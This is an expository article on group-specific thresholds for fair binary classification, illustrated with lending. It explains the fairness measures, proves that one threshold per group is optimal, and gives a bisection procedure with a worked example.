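# Group-specific decision thresholds for fair binary classification, and what they save in computing

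## Scores, thresholds and measures of group fairness

Group-specific thresholding is a method for reducing differences in how automated yes-or-no decisions treat groups of people, such as men and women or members of different races. Many such decisions use a statistical model to estimate how likely each case is to turn out well. The decision-maker says yes whenever the estimate exceeds a fixed number, the threshold. Group-specific thresholding leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. The method comes from algorithmic fairness, the part of machine learning research concerned with measuring and reducing such differences.

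Lending is the usual example. US lenders turned down more than 526,000 applications for home-purchase mortgages in 2024, about one in six. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (Garcia and Garriga, 2026) analysed over 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and found that, after controlling for the lender and applicants' finances, the denial rate was 7.8 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White ones. These figures cover all kinds of underwriting, so they measure the racial gap in lending, not the behaviour of any one model.

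### From a score to a decision

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, here the applicants a lender approves and those it refuses. Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default, and Ŷ is 1 when the lender approves. X is what the lender knows about the applicant, such as income and credit history. A is the applicant's protected group, which consists of people who share a value of an attribute such as sex or race. We want to compare outcomes across these groups, and for now we consider only two, A = 1 and A = 0.

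Most classifiers first use a model to turn the applicant's data into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that Y = 1. They then approve the applicant if the score is above the threshold. The true probability is η_a(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x), the share of repayers among people in group a with data x.

Where should the threshold sit? Suppose an applicant's score p is the true probability of repayment. Approving is a mistake with probability 1 − p and refusing is a mistake with probability p, so approval is the safer choice exactly when p > 1/2. The same reasoning applies to every applicant separately, which is why a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest errors overall. (At exactly 1/2 the choice makes no difference.)

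That treats both errors as equally bad, and lenders seldom do. Approving someone who defaults is a false positive, and refusing someone who would have repaid is a false negative. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gives a false positive a cost of c and a false negative a cost of 1 − c. Approving then costs c(1 − p) on average and refusing costs (1 − c)p. Approving costs less when p > c, so the best threshold is c. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) considers a lender who breaks even when 18% of borrowers default. For that lender, a false positive costs about four and a half times as much as a false negative (82/18). So c = 0.82, and the lender should approve only people with more than an 82% chance of repaying.

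Both calculations assume that the scores are right, which can be checked only across many applicants, because a single applicant either repays or does not. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive the score s, a share s turn out positive, so that 60% of applicants scored 0.6 repay. Calibration by group requires this within each protected group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that if a score of 0.6 corresponded to different repayment rates in two groups, a decision-maker would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. Ordinary training often produces calibration by group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, fitted a standard model to census data on income from California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were close to calibrated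 for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

### One threshold, two groups

Calibrated scores and a common threshold can still produce very different results for two groups. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 applicants, and the model gives only four different scores to keep the arithmetic short.

| Score | Group 1, applicants | Group 1, would repay | Group 0, applicants | Group 0, would repay |
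|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups. The base rate, the share of a group that would repay, is 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. With a threshold of 1/2 for everyone, the lender approves people with scores of 0.6 or 0.8.

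| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved, would default | 200 | 100 |
| Refused, would repay | 100 | 200 |
| Refused, would default | 200 | 500 |
| Selection rate | 70% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 17% |

The selection rate is the share of a whole group that the lender approves. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers approved (500 of 600 in group 1), and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters approved (200 of 400). The lender makes 300 errors in each group, so overall accuracy is the same for both. But two thirds of the errors in group 1 are loans that go bad, while two thirds of those in group 0 are refusals of people who would have repaid.

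This rule does not use group membership, but the gap arises because repayers in group 0 tend to have lower scores. Hardt and colleagues found the same pattern in real credit scores from 2003. A FICO score of 620, a common threshold for prime loans, corresponded to a non-default rate of 82%. Among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely than White or Asian people to qualify at that threshold.

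### Four measures of group fairness

Each of the common measures picks one or two of these rates and requires them to be equal across groups. Demographic parity concerns the selection rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).

Someone might favor demographic parity because they believe every group has an equal claim to loans. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers. Hardt and colleagues are much more critical of it. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. And when base rates differ, even a lender who could foresee every default would violate it.

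Their own proposal, equal opportunity, concerns the true positive rate:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0).

Equal opportunity is meant to give people who would pay back a loan the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. It places no condition on how often people who would default get loans.

Predictive equality does the reverse and concerns the false positive rate:

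Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0).

In lending, equal false positive rates mean that applicants who would default are equally likely in both groups to get a loan they cannot repay. The case for equalising these rates is stronger where a positive decision burdens the person. The best-known example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend.

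Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. It is attractive because a model cannot meet it by being accurate only for the majority.

People rarely insist on exact equality, since it can reduce accuracy considerably. They measure the disparity, which is the rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0, and set a tolerance δ, the largest disparity they will accept in either direction. In the example, the disparity is 40 percentage points for demographic parity and 33 for both equal opportunity and predictive equality. For equalized odds, Zeng and colleagues take the larger of its two gaps, which is also 33 points. A tolerance of δ = 0.05 would allow 5 points. The measured disparity is an estimate, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that in small groups a breach of the limit may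 be due only to noise.

Suppose the lender adopts equal opportunity with δ = 0.05, keeps the threshold of 1/2 for group 1 and lowers the threshold for group 0 to 0.3. It then also approves the 300 people in group 0 who scored 0.4, of whom 120 would repay and 180 would default. The true positive rate in group 0 rises from 50% to 80%, within about three percentage points of the rate in group 1. The lender makes 60 more errors, and accuracy over both groups falls from 70% to 67%. Raising the threshold for group 1 to 0.7 instead would bring the true positive rates equally close and add the same number of errors, but the lender would refuse 300 more people in group 1.

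The lower threshold for group 0 happens to bring the false positive rates within about three points as well. It does not achieve demographic parity, since the selection rates are still 70% and 60%. In general, when base rates differ, no useful and imperfect rule can equalise all of these measures at once. An identity that Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use makes the reason plain. With π for a group's base rate,

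selection rate = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate.

If both error rates are the same for two groups but π differs, their selection rates must also differ, unless the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar conflict for calibration. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score calibrated in each group cannot also have the same average in both groups both for repayers and for defaulters. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) trace the dispute over fairness measures to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and add that approximate fairness is still possible where exact fairness is not.

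These calibration results concern the scores, however, and group-specific thresholds do not change the scores. A lender can therefore keep a calibrated score and still equalise error rates in its decisions, but the share of approved applicants who would repay changes. Under the common threshold, 71% of approved applicants in group 1 and 67% in group 0 would repay. Lowering the threshold for group 0 reduces its share to 53%.

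The choice of fairness measure can greatly affect a lender's profit, depending on the data. Using the 2003 credit scores and a break-even point of 82%, Hardt and colleagues compared several rules with the most profitable one, which sets a separate threshold for each racial group without regard to fairness. A single threshold for all groups earned 99.3% of that rule's profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Barocas and colleagues caution that this kind of analysis may be too pessimistic, because it only sets thresholds on a finished score, without retraining the score with the fairness measure in mind.

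### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

Retraining is one of several ways to meet a fairness measure, and researchers sort the methods by the stage at which they act.

Pre-processing changes the training data before training, for instance by giving some past loans more weight or resampling them. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this practice as a way to weaken the link between group and outcome. The lender can then train the model as usual, though Zeng and colleagues note that disparity may persist in the result.

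In-processing changes the training procedure, typically by constraining disparity or adding a penalty for it to the training loss. It can give the best results because it accounts for the fairness measure while fitting the model. However, it requires access to the raw data and the training code, and many versions work only for particular kinds of model.

Post-processing changes only how a trained model's outputs are used. It needs no retraining and works even when a lender has bought the score from someone else and cannot see how it is computed.

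Setting group-specific thresholds is a post-processing method. It uses one model and one set of scores, but applies a separate threshold to each protected group. The lender has to know each applicant's group when making the decision, and a common objection is that the rule openly holds different groups to different standards. Zeng and colleagues prove that, if the scores equal the true probabilities, a rule of this form is the most accurate of all rules that keep the disparity within δ.

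## Why the most accurate fair rule uses one threshold per group

Many rules can keep the disparity within a tolerance. A lender could draw lots, or turn away some of the safest applicants in the favoured group. Group-specific thresholds make fewer errors than any of these. The proof relies on the fact that each decision adds a fixed amount to the error rate and a fixed amount to the disparity, whatever the lender decides about everyone else.

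### Adding up errors and disparity

Let f(x, a) be the probability that the lender approves someone in group a with data x. In most rules f is always 0 or 1, but values in between let the lender decide at random, which matters when scores tie.

For a person whose true probability of repayment is η, approving instead of refusing changes the expected number of errors by (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. Writing E for an average over the whole population,

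error rate = E[η_A(X)] + E[f(X, A) · (1 − 2η_A(X))].

The first term is the error rate of a lender who refuses everyone, and it does not depend on f. Minimising the error rate therefore means maximising E[f · (2η − 1)]. The quantity 2η − 1 is the gain from approving a person. It is 0.6 for someone with an 80% chance of repaying, zero at 50%, and −0.6 at 20%.

Disparity has the same form. If p_a is the share of the population in group a, the selection rate in group 1 is the population average of f, counting only people in group 1, divided by p_1. Subtracting the rate in group 0 gives

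disparity = E[f(X, A) · w(X, A)],

where the weight w is 1/p_1 for people in group 1 and −1/p_0 for people in group 0. The weight measures how much approving a person adds to the disparity, and it is negative in group 0 because approvals there narrow the gap.

Zeng and colleagues call any disparity of this form linear, and show that the disparities for equal opportunity and predictive equality are also linear. Equal opportunity counts only people who would repay. The lender cannot tell who they are, so each person counts in proportion to η. Let r_a and d_a be the shares of the whole population who belong to group a and would repay or default, respectively. The weight for equal opportunity is then η/r_1 in group 1 and −η/r_0 in group 0. For predictive equality, it is (1 − η)/d_1 in group 1 and −(1 − η)/d_0 in group 0.

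### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

The lender now has to maximize one average, E[f · (2η − 1)], while keeping another, E[f · w], within a limit. Statisticians face the same problem when they design a test to detect a real effect as often as possible while keeping false alarms below a set rate. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test does this best. The generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma extends their result to any objective and any constraints that are linear in f.

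It works like shopping on a budget. Suppose that group 1 has the higher rate, and that the disparity exceeds δ when everyone faces a threshold of 1/2. The tolerance δ is then an allowance. Approving someone in group 1 uses up part of it, and approving someone in group 0 gives some back. Put a price t ≥ 0 on each unit of the allowance, and approve a person exactly when the gain exceeds the price of the allowance used:

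2η − 1 > t · w.

If this rule uses the whole allowance, so that its disparity is exactly δ, no other rule with a disparity of at most δ is more accurate. To see why, call the rule f and let h be any rival. For every person,

(f − h) · (2η − 1 − t · w) ≥ 0.

Where the second bracket is positive, f is 1 and h cannot be larger. Where it is negative, f is 0 and h cannot be smaller. Averaging over the population and rearranging,

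E[f · (2η − 1)] − E[h · (2η − 1)] ≥ t · (E[f · w] − E[h · w]).

The right-hand side is at least zero because f has disparity δ and h has disparity at most δ. The gain of h is therefore no larger than the gain of f.

Rearranging the approval condition gives the main theorem of Zeng and colleagues. The lender should approve when

η_a(x) > 1/2 + (t/2) · w(x, a).

When group 0 has the higher rate, swapping the groups in the same argument gives a negative t. When the disparity is already within the tolerance, t is zero and the threshold is 1/2 for everyone. If a false positive incurs a loss of c and a false negative a loss of 1 − c, the condition becomes η_a(x) > c + t · w(x, a), with t now measured in units of loss.

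### Thresholds for three fairness measures

For demographic parity, the weight is the same for everyone in a group, so the right-hand side is a single number per group. For equal opportunity, the weight contains η, so we also have to isolate η. In group 1, the condition is 2η − 1 > tη/r_1. Collecting the terms in η gives η(2 − t/r_1) > 1, or η > r_1/(2r_1 − t), where the right-hand side again depends only on the group. The same step works for predictive equality.

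| Measure | Weight, group 1 | Weight, group 0 | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1/p_1 | −1/p_0 | 1/2 + t/(2p_1) | 1/2 − t/(2p_0) |
| Equal opportunity | η/r_1 | −η/r_0 | r_1/(2r_1 − t) | r_0/(2r_0 + t) |
| Predictive equality | (1 − η)/d_1 | −(1 − η)/d_0 | (d_1 + t)/(2d_1 + t) | (d_0 − t)/(2d_0 − t) |

A single number t, the shift parameter, fixes both thresholds. All six thresholds equal 1/2 when t = 0. As t grows, the threshold for group 1 rises and the threshold for group 0 falls.

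The two thresholds for demographic parity fit into one formula, 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a), because 2a − 1 is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group 0. In the corollary where Zeng and colleagues list their three thresholds, the denominator is misprinted as p_a. Putting the correct t into that version would move both thresholds twice as far from 1/2 as they should go. Their theorem leads to 2p_a, and their definition of t in the same corollary uses it. The 2 also appears in two companion papers, *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024). *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021) derives the same shift for the case of two outcomes.

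Under demographic parity, the smaller group's threshold moves further from 1/2. Suppose group 1 is 80% of applicants, group 0 is 20%, and t = 0.1. Group 1's threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, while group 0's falls to 0.25. With 1,000 applicants, the lender can raise group 0's selection rate by one percentage point by approving two more people, but must refuse eight more to lower group 1's rate by one point. Each changed decision in the smaller group closes the gap by four times as much, which justifies four times the loss in accuracy. The average of the two thresholds, weighted by group size, stays at 1/2.

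For equal opportunity, the number of would-be repayers in each group matters instead of the group's size. For predictive equality, the number of would-be defaulters in each group matters.

### Why the smallest shift is best

A lender can search for the right t knowing that the disparity never rises as t grows and the error rate never falls as t moves away from zero.

A small increase in t changes decisions only for people close to the thresholds. In group 1 some approvals become refusals, and in group 0 some refusals become approvals. Both changes reduce the disparity, which is the rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0.

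At t = 0, every decision matches the more likely outcome. As t increases from zero, the people in group 1 who lose approval all have η above 1/2, and the people in group 0 who gain it all have η below 1/2. Each changed decision therefore goes against the more likely outcome, so the expected number of errors can only rise. The same holds as t decreases from zero, with the groups' roles reversed.

The lender should therefore choose the t closest to zero that keeps the disparity within the tolerance, between −δ and δ. This requires searching over only one number, however many variables the model uses.

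For demographic parity, the search also never has to take t above the population share of the smaller group. When t reaches p_1, the threshold for group 1 is 1 and the lender approves nobody in that group. When t reaches p_0, the threshold for group 0 is 0 and the lender approves practically everyone in that group. In either case, group 1 can no longer have the higher selection rate.

With a strict tolerance, t = 0 is seldom good enough. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, point out that a single threshold usually produces unequal rates even when two groups have the same average risk. They simulated two such groups, one with more people at high risk. The common threshold selected more people from that group and also gave it a higher false positive rate, because these rates depend on the whole distribution of scores in each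 group, not just the average.

### The price of reducing disparity

The size of the shift parameter, |t|, is also the accuracy lost per unit of disparity removed at the lender's current thresholds. Someone exactly at a threshold satisfies 2η − 1 = t · w. Reversing the decision on that person adds |2η − 1| expected errors and removes |w| of disparity, and the ratio of the two is |t|.

In the earlier lending example, lowering the threshold for group 0 to 0.3 cut the gap in true positive rates by 30 percentage points and accuracy by 3, a loss of 0.1 points of accuracy for each point of gap closed. The formula gives the same ratio for a single applicant in group 0 with a score of 0.4. Approving that person adds 0.2 expected errors, and the weight is 0.4/0.2 = 2 in absolute value, so the ratio is 0.2/2 = 0.1. Rejecting an applicant in group 1 with a score of 0.6 also adds 0.2 expected errors,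 and the weight is 0.6/0.3 = 2, so the ratio is again 0.1. Raising the threshold for group 1 would therefore have added just as many errors for the same reduction in the gap.

Zeng and colleagues turn the idea into a pair of bounds. Write T(δ) for the lowest error rate possible with tolerance δ, and t(δ) for the shift that achieves it. If group 1 has the higher rate and the lender tightens the tolerance from δ₂ to a smaller δ₁, then

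t(δ₂) · (δ₂ − δ₁) ≤ T(δ₁) − T(δ₂) ≤ t(δ₁) · (δ₂ − δ₁).

The extra error lies between the old and new values of t, each multiplied by the disparity removed. As the change in t shrinks, these two bounds converge, so t is the steepness of the trade-off curve between error and disparity.

For demographic parity, t never exceeds the smaller group's share of the population, so removing one point of disparity lowers accuracy by at most that share of a point. If the smaller group is 10% of applicants and the selection rates differ by 40 points, full parity lowers accuracy by at most 4 points. The lender could always reach parity by changing decisions for 40% of the small group, which is 4% of all applicants, and each change adds at most one error.

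The trade-off curve is also convex, meaning that each further reduction in disparity raises the error rate by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. The lender first reverses decisions on people with scores near 1/2, which adds the least error, and then moves on to people whose outcomes are more predictable. Convexity also follows from choosing between rules at random. Suppose one rule has a disparity of 10 points and an error rate of 20%, and another has no disparity and an error rate of 24%. A lender who tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between the rules gets a disparity of 5 points and an error rate of 22%. The best rule with a disparity of 5 points must do at least as well, so the curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points.

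On real data, too, removing a point of disparity lowers accuracy more when less disparity remains. Zeng and colleagues set thresholds for demographic parity at a range of tolerances on Adult, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records. Reducing the measured disparity from 13.5 to 11.5 points lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 80.7%, or about 0.05 points of accuracy per point of disparity. Reducing it from 3.3 to 1.3 points lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 79.4%, or about 0.15 points per point. These rates are rough because accuracy is rounded to a tenth of a point, but the second is about three times the first.

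How sharply the trade-off curve bends depends on how uncertain the outcomes are. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out the curve for two invented populations. In one, the data determined every person's outcome, and any trade-off was a straight line. In the other, the probability of a positive outcome rose gradually, and the trade-off was curved. They also proved that the curve is convex for measures based on differences between rates, but caution that their proof does not cover the ratio of two selection rates, which US employment regulators use in their "80% rule".

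### When scores tie

We have assumed so far that the lender can bring the disparity to exactly δ by moving t. This is possible if scores vary smoothly, but many scoring systems give the same score to many people. Moving a threshold past such a score changes all of their decisions at once, and the disparity can jump from above δ to well below it.

To fix this, the lender can choose at random among people exactly at the threshold, approving just enough of them to make the gap equal δ. These people all satisfy 2η − 1 = t · w, so the proof above holds whatever the lender decides about them. In the lending example, a threshold of 0.3 for group 0 left a gap of about 3 points, although the tolerance allowed 5. Approving a random 94% of the group 0 applicants who scored 0.4 would bring the gap to exactly 5 points, with about 57 extra errors instead of 60.

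*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proves that the most accurate rule under exact fairness still has one threshold per group, though it may need a lottery at each threshold. The paper gives an example in which the lottery is necessary. In lending terms, the example has 12 applicants, and the lender wants equal selection rates. Group 1 has seven applicants: three certain to default and four with an even chance of repaying. Group 0 has five: three certain to default and two certain to repay.

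Without a lottery, anyone who treats equal applicants equally can approve 0, 3/7, 4/7 or all of group 1, and 0, 2/5, 3/5 or all of group 0. The only matches are to refuse everybody or approve everybody. Refusing everybody is the better of the two, and it gives an expected error rate of one third. With a lottery, the lender can approve the two certain repayers in group 0, a rate of 40%, and give each of the four uncertain applicants in group 1 a 70% chance, which also makes 40% on average. The expected error rate is then one sixth, as low as without any fairness requirement, because for people with even odds both decisions are equally risky. (Alabdulmohsin gives the chance as one half, but that would select only 2/7 of group 1.)

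Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid lotteries in their theorem by assuming that no two people share a score. They consider this assumption mild because smoothing the scores by a tiny amount would make it true. In practice, smoothing tied scores with random noise breaks the ties by lottery, and they broke ties at random in their own experiments.

An applicant may well object to a lottery. A lender who wants to avoid one can choose the nearest fixed thresholds that meet the tolerance and accept the extra errors, which become fewer as the scores become finer.

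### How the result developed

Researchers developed this result over about eight years. Hardt and colleagues proposed adjusting an existing score separately for each group, using only the score and the group. They stated that if the original score is the best possible, the adjusted rule is the best possible under equalized odds or equal opportunity. They required exact equality between groups.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues considered the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues optimal for equal false positive rates too, but wrote that this had not been proved. In 2017 they proved it for decisions to detain or release defendants before trial. They defined the best rule as the one that prevents the most violent crime, minus a fixed penalty for each person detained.

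Under demographic parity, whatever share of each group a judge detains, it is best to detain the riskiest people in that group. For equal false positive rates, the argument starts with any rule that does not use thresholds. In some group, that rule detains certain people while releasing others who are more dangerous. If the judge swaps some of these people, the new detainees are more likely to be people who would have offended, so the false positive rate falls. The judge can then detain more high-risk people until the rate returns to its original level. The new rule detains the same number of people who would not have offended and more who would have, so it prevents more crime.

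The swap leaves every group's false positive rate unchanged, so the argument also works when the rates may differ by up to δ. It shows that the best rule has a threshold for each group, but it doesn't give a formula for the thresholds.

Menon and Williamson combined errors and fairness into a single objective, with a multiplier λ that sets the importance of fairness, and derived the best rule for each λ. When the rule can use group membership, the best rule applies a constant threshold to each group. A user can vary λ without retraining the model, but has to find by trial and error which λ produces the desired disparity.

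Chzhen and colleagues (2019) and Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) then gave explicit formulas for exact fairness, one paper for demographic parity and the other for equal opportunity. Zeng and colleagues credit both papers, but they match the papers to the measures differently in their text and in their comparison table.

Zeng and colleagues introduced the Neyman–Pearson argument in their 2022 manuscript. The argument links the thresholds directly to a tolerance chosen in advance, allows for ties, and covers demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and equal overall accuracy. The 2024 paper, which replaces that manuscript, extends the argument to every linear measure of disparity and to several constraints at once, and adds methods that change the data or the training. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) applies the same lemma to data that are whole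 curves, such as measurements over time. There too, the best rule uses the smallest shift that meets the tolerance.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires the true probabilities η_a(x), which no lender has. Lenders must use a model's estimates, and if these are wrong, a lender following the formula may reverse the wrong decisions. Thresholds set on these estimates can still equalise the rates, but the resulting rule may not be the most accurate one that does so. Zeng and colleagues show that estimating the thresholds from a limited sample can add further error, even with the best possible method.

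If the score is calibrated within each group, group-specific thresholds are the most accurate fair rule among those that use only the score and the group. This is because a calibrated score is the true probability for a lender who knows only the score and the group, so the derivation holds with the score in place of x. The guarantee is weaker, since a lender with a better model might be more accurate.

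Calibrated scores can differ greatly from true probabilities. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants. Twenty per cent of both Black and white defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores such information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. Every score is calibrated, yet the official detains no white defendants. Changing the thresholds could equalise the detention rates, but it would not identify the more dangerous white defendants, because all white defendants have the same score.

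The lender must also know each applicant's group when deciding, both to compute η_a(x) and to choose the threshold. Without that knowledge, the best rule no longer uses two fixed thresholds. Menon and Williamson show that the threshold for demographic parity then depends on the probability, given a person's data, that they belong to a particular group. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives corrections for several protected attributes that also vary from person to person.

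## How to find the thresholds by a one-dimensional search

A lender with a trained model can find the two thresholds with a short program that scores past applicants, measures the disparity and adjusts the shift parameter t until the disparity is within the tolerance. Zeng and colleagues called this procedure FairBayes in their 2022 manuscript and the Fair Plug-In Rule in their 2024 paper. "Plug-in" means that the formulas for the thresholds use estimates from data in place of the true probabilities and group shares.

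### The procedure

The lender first fits a model with no fairness constraint. Almost any kind of model works, but the training loss should be smallest when the model outputs the true probabilities. If someone's true probability of repayment is η and the model outputs s, the average squared error is η(1 − s)² + (1 − η)s², which is smallest at s = η. Log loss, the usual choice for classifiers, has its minimum at the same point. Counting errors would not work, because all scores on the correct side of 1/2 give the same error rate.

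Next, the lender scores held-out data, meaning past applicants not used in training. The published version of FairBayes reuses the training data for this step, which is risky with a flexible model because it is often overconfident about cases it was trained on. For demographic parity, the lender needs only the applicants' scores and groups, so the held-out data can include people whose loans are still running.

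The lender also needs each group's share of the population, usually estimated by its share of the held-out data. If the held-out data include extra people from the smaller group by design, the shares should come from the applicant pool instead.

The rest is a search for t. Here it is for demographic parity, where group 1 is whichever group has the higher selection rate at a threshold of 1/2:

```
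Inputs: held-out scores and groups, shares p₁ and p₀,
        tolerance δ, precision ε

D(t) = share of group 1 scoring above 1/2 + t/(2p₁)
       − share of group 0 scoring above 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

if D(0) ≤ δ:
    return 1/2 for both groups

lower = 0
upper = the smaller of p₁ and p₀
while upper − lower > ε:
    t = (lower + upper)/2
    if D(t) > δ:
        lower = t
    else:
        upper = t

return 1/2 + upper/(2p₁) for group 1
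       1/2 − upper/(2p₀) for group 0
```

The program searches by bisection, keeping an interval that contains the answer and halving it at each step. This works because the disparity never rises as t grows. If the disparity at the midpoint is above δ, it is also above δ for every smaller t, so the midpoint becomes the new lower end. Otherwise the midpoint is large enough and becomes the new upper end. The program returns the upper end because the disparity there is at most δ.

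The loop printed in the 2024 paper has two misprints. It lowers the upper end when the disparity is still above δ, and it takes (upper − lower)/2 as the midpoint. In the worked example below, with a tolerance of 0.10 and the paper's starting bracket of [0, 1], the printed loop would never finish, because t would settle near 1/3 while the bracket stayed two thirds wide. The paper's formula for the estimated disparity also divides by each group's size twice. The 2022 manuscript gives the correct formula, which is the difference between two selection rates.

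If the two kinds of error have different weights, the search starts from c instead of 1/2, and the thresholds become c + t/p₁ and c − t/p₀. For the earlier lender with c = 0.82, group 1's threshold reaches 1 at t = 0.18p₁ and group 0's reaches 0 at t = 0.82p₀, so the smaller of these two values is the upper end of the bracket.

### A worked example

Suppose group 1 makes up 60% of applicants, with true repayment probabilities spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. Group 0 makes up the other 40%, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The model's scores equal the true probabilities.

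With a threshold of 1/2 for everyone, the lender approves 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of group 1 and 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of group 0. The disparity is 0.25. For a shift of t, the thresholds are 1/2 + t/1.2 and 1/2 − t/0.8, which give these selection rates:

group 1: 0.625 − 1.042t

group 0: 0.375 + 1.563t

The disparity is therefore D(t) = 0.25 − 2.604t. It reaches zero at t = 0.096, where the thresholds are 0.58 and 0.38 and the lender approves 52.5% of each group.

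At a threshold of 1/2, the lender's accuracy is 71.25% in both groups. Three eighths of group 1 have probabilities below 1/2, and the lender is correct for 65% of them on average. For the other five eighths, it is correct for 75% on average. Group 0 is a mirror image of group 1, so its accuracy is the same.

Moving a group's threshold by s changes the decision for a fraction s/0.8 of the group. Each changed decision adds between 0 and 2s expected errors, depending on how far the person's probability is from 1/2. The average is s, so the group's error rate rises by s²/0.8. The rise is 0.8 percentage points in group 1, where s = 0.08, and 1.8 points in group 0, where s = 0.12. The average rise, weighted by group size, is 1.2 points, so overall accuracy falls from 71.25% to 70.05%.

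A tolerance of δ = 0.10 requires t = 0.0576, which gives thresholds of 0.548 and 0.428 and selection rates of 56.5% and 46.5%. This removes 60% of the disparity and lowers accuracy by 0.43 points, which is 36% of the loss under full parity.

In this example we could solve for t directly, but with real data the lender has to search. The table shows the first six steps of bisection for δ = 0.10, starting from the bracket [0, 0.4].

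| Step | t | Threshold, group 1 | Threshold, group 0 | Disparity | New bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.250 | −0.271 | [0, 0.2] |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.583 | 0.375 | −0.010 | [0, 0.1] |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.542 | 0.438 | 0.120 | [0.05, 0.1] |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.563 | 0.406 | 0.055 | [0.05, 0.075] |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.552 | 0.422 | 0.087 | [0.05, 0.0625] |
| 6 | 0.05625 | 0.547 | 0.430 | 0.104 | [0.05625, 0.0625] |

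At step 1 the shift is so large that group 0 has the higher selection rate. At step 2 the disparity is already within the tolerance, but the search continues because a smaller shift would reduce accuracy less. Twelve steps are enough to find t to within 0.0001.

The example also shows that a poor estimate of the group shares does little harm. A lender who wrongly took both shares to be 50% would get thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4. Parity would still hold, with both selection rates at 50%, because the search measures the disparity directly. But the shift would be poorly divided between the groups, so accuracy would fall by 1.25 points instead of 1.20.

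### One model or one per group

The thresholds apply to the probability of repayment given a person's data and group, so the model must account for the group. The 2022 manuscript fits a single model with the group as one of its inputs. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes the same algorithm with a separate model for each group.

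Separate models let each variable have a different relationship with repayment in each group. For example, income might predict repayment well in one group and poorly in the other. But each model learns only from its own group, so the smaller group's model can be poor. A single model learns from everyone. In a simple model such as logistic regression, though, adding the group as an input only shifts all of that group's scores by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so the model would miss the difference in how well income predicts repayment. A more flexible model can learn such differences if it has enough data.

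A lender who bought a score that ignores the group can still use the search. The lender should first check that the score is calibrated within each group, and recalibrate it if not.

Some models output log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), instead of probabilities. Sakata and Fukuchi give the thresholds for demographic parity on that scale, equivalent to log((p₁ + t)/(p₁ − t)) for group 1 and −log((p₀ + t)/(p₀ − t)) for group 0. In the worked example, the thresholds for full parity are about 0.32 and −0.49, which give everyone the same decision as probability thresholds of 0.58 and 0.38.

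### Bisection or a grid

Instead of bisecting, a lender can start at t = 0 and raise t in small equal steps, recording the disparity and accuracy each time, until the disparity changes sign. Zeng and colleagues include this version for drawing the whole trade-off curve. It suits a lender who has not yet chosen a tolerance and wants to see how much accuracy would be lost at each one. In the worked example, ten steps of 0.01 cover every tolerance from 0.25 down to zero.

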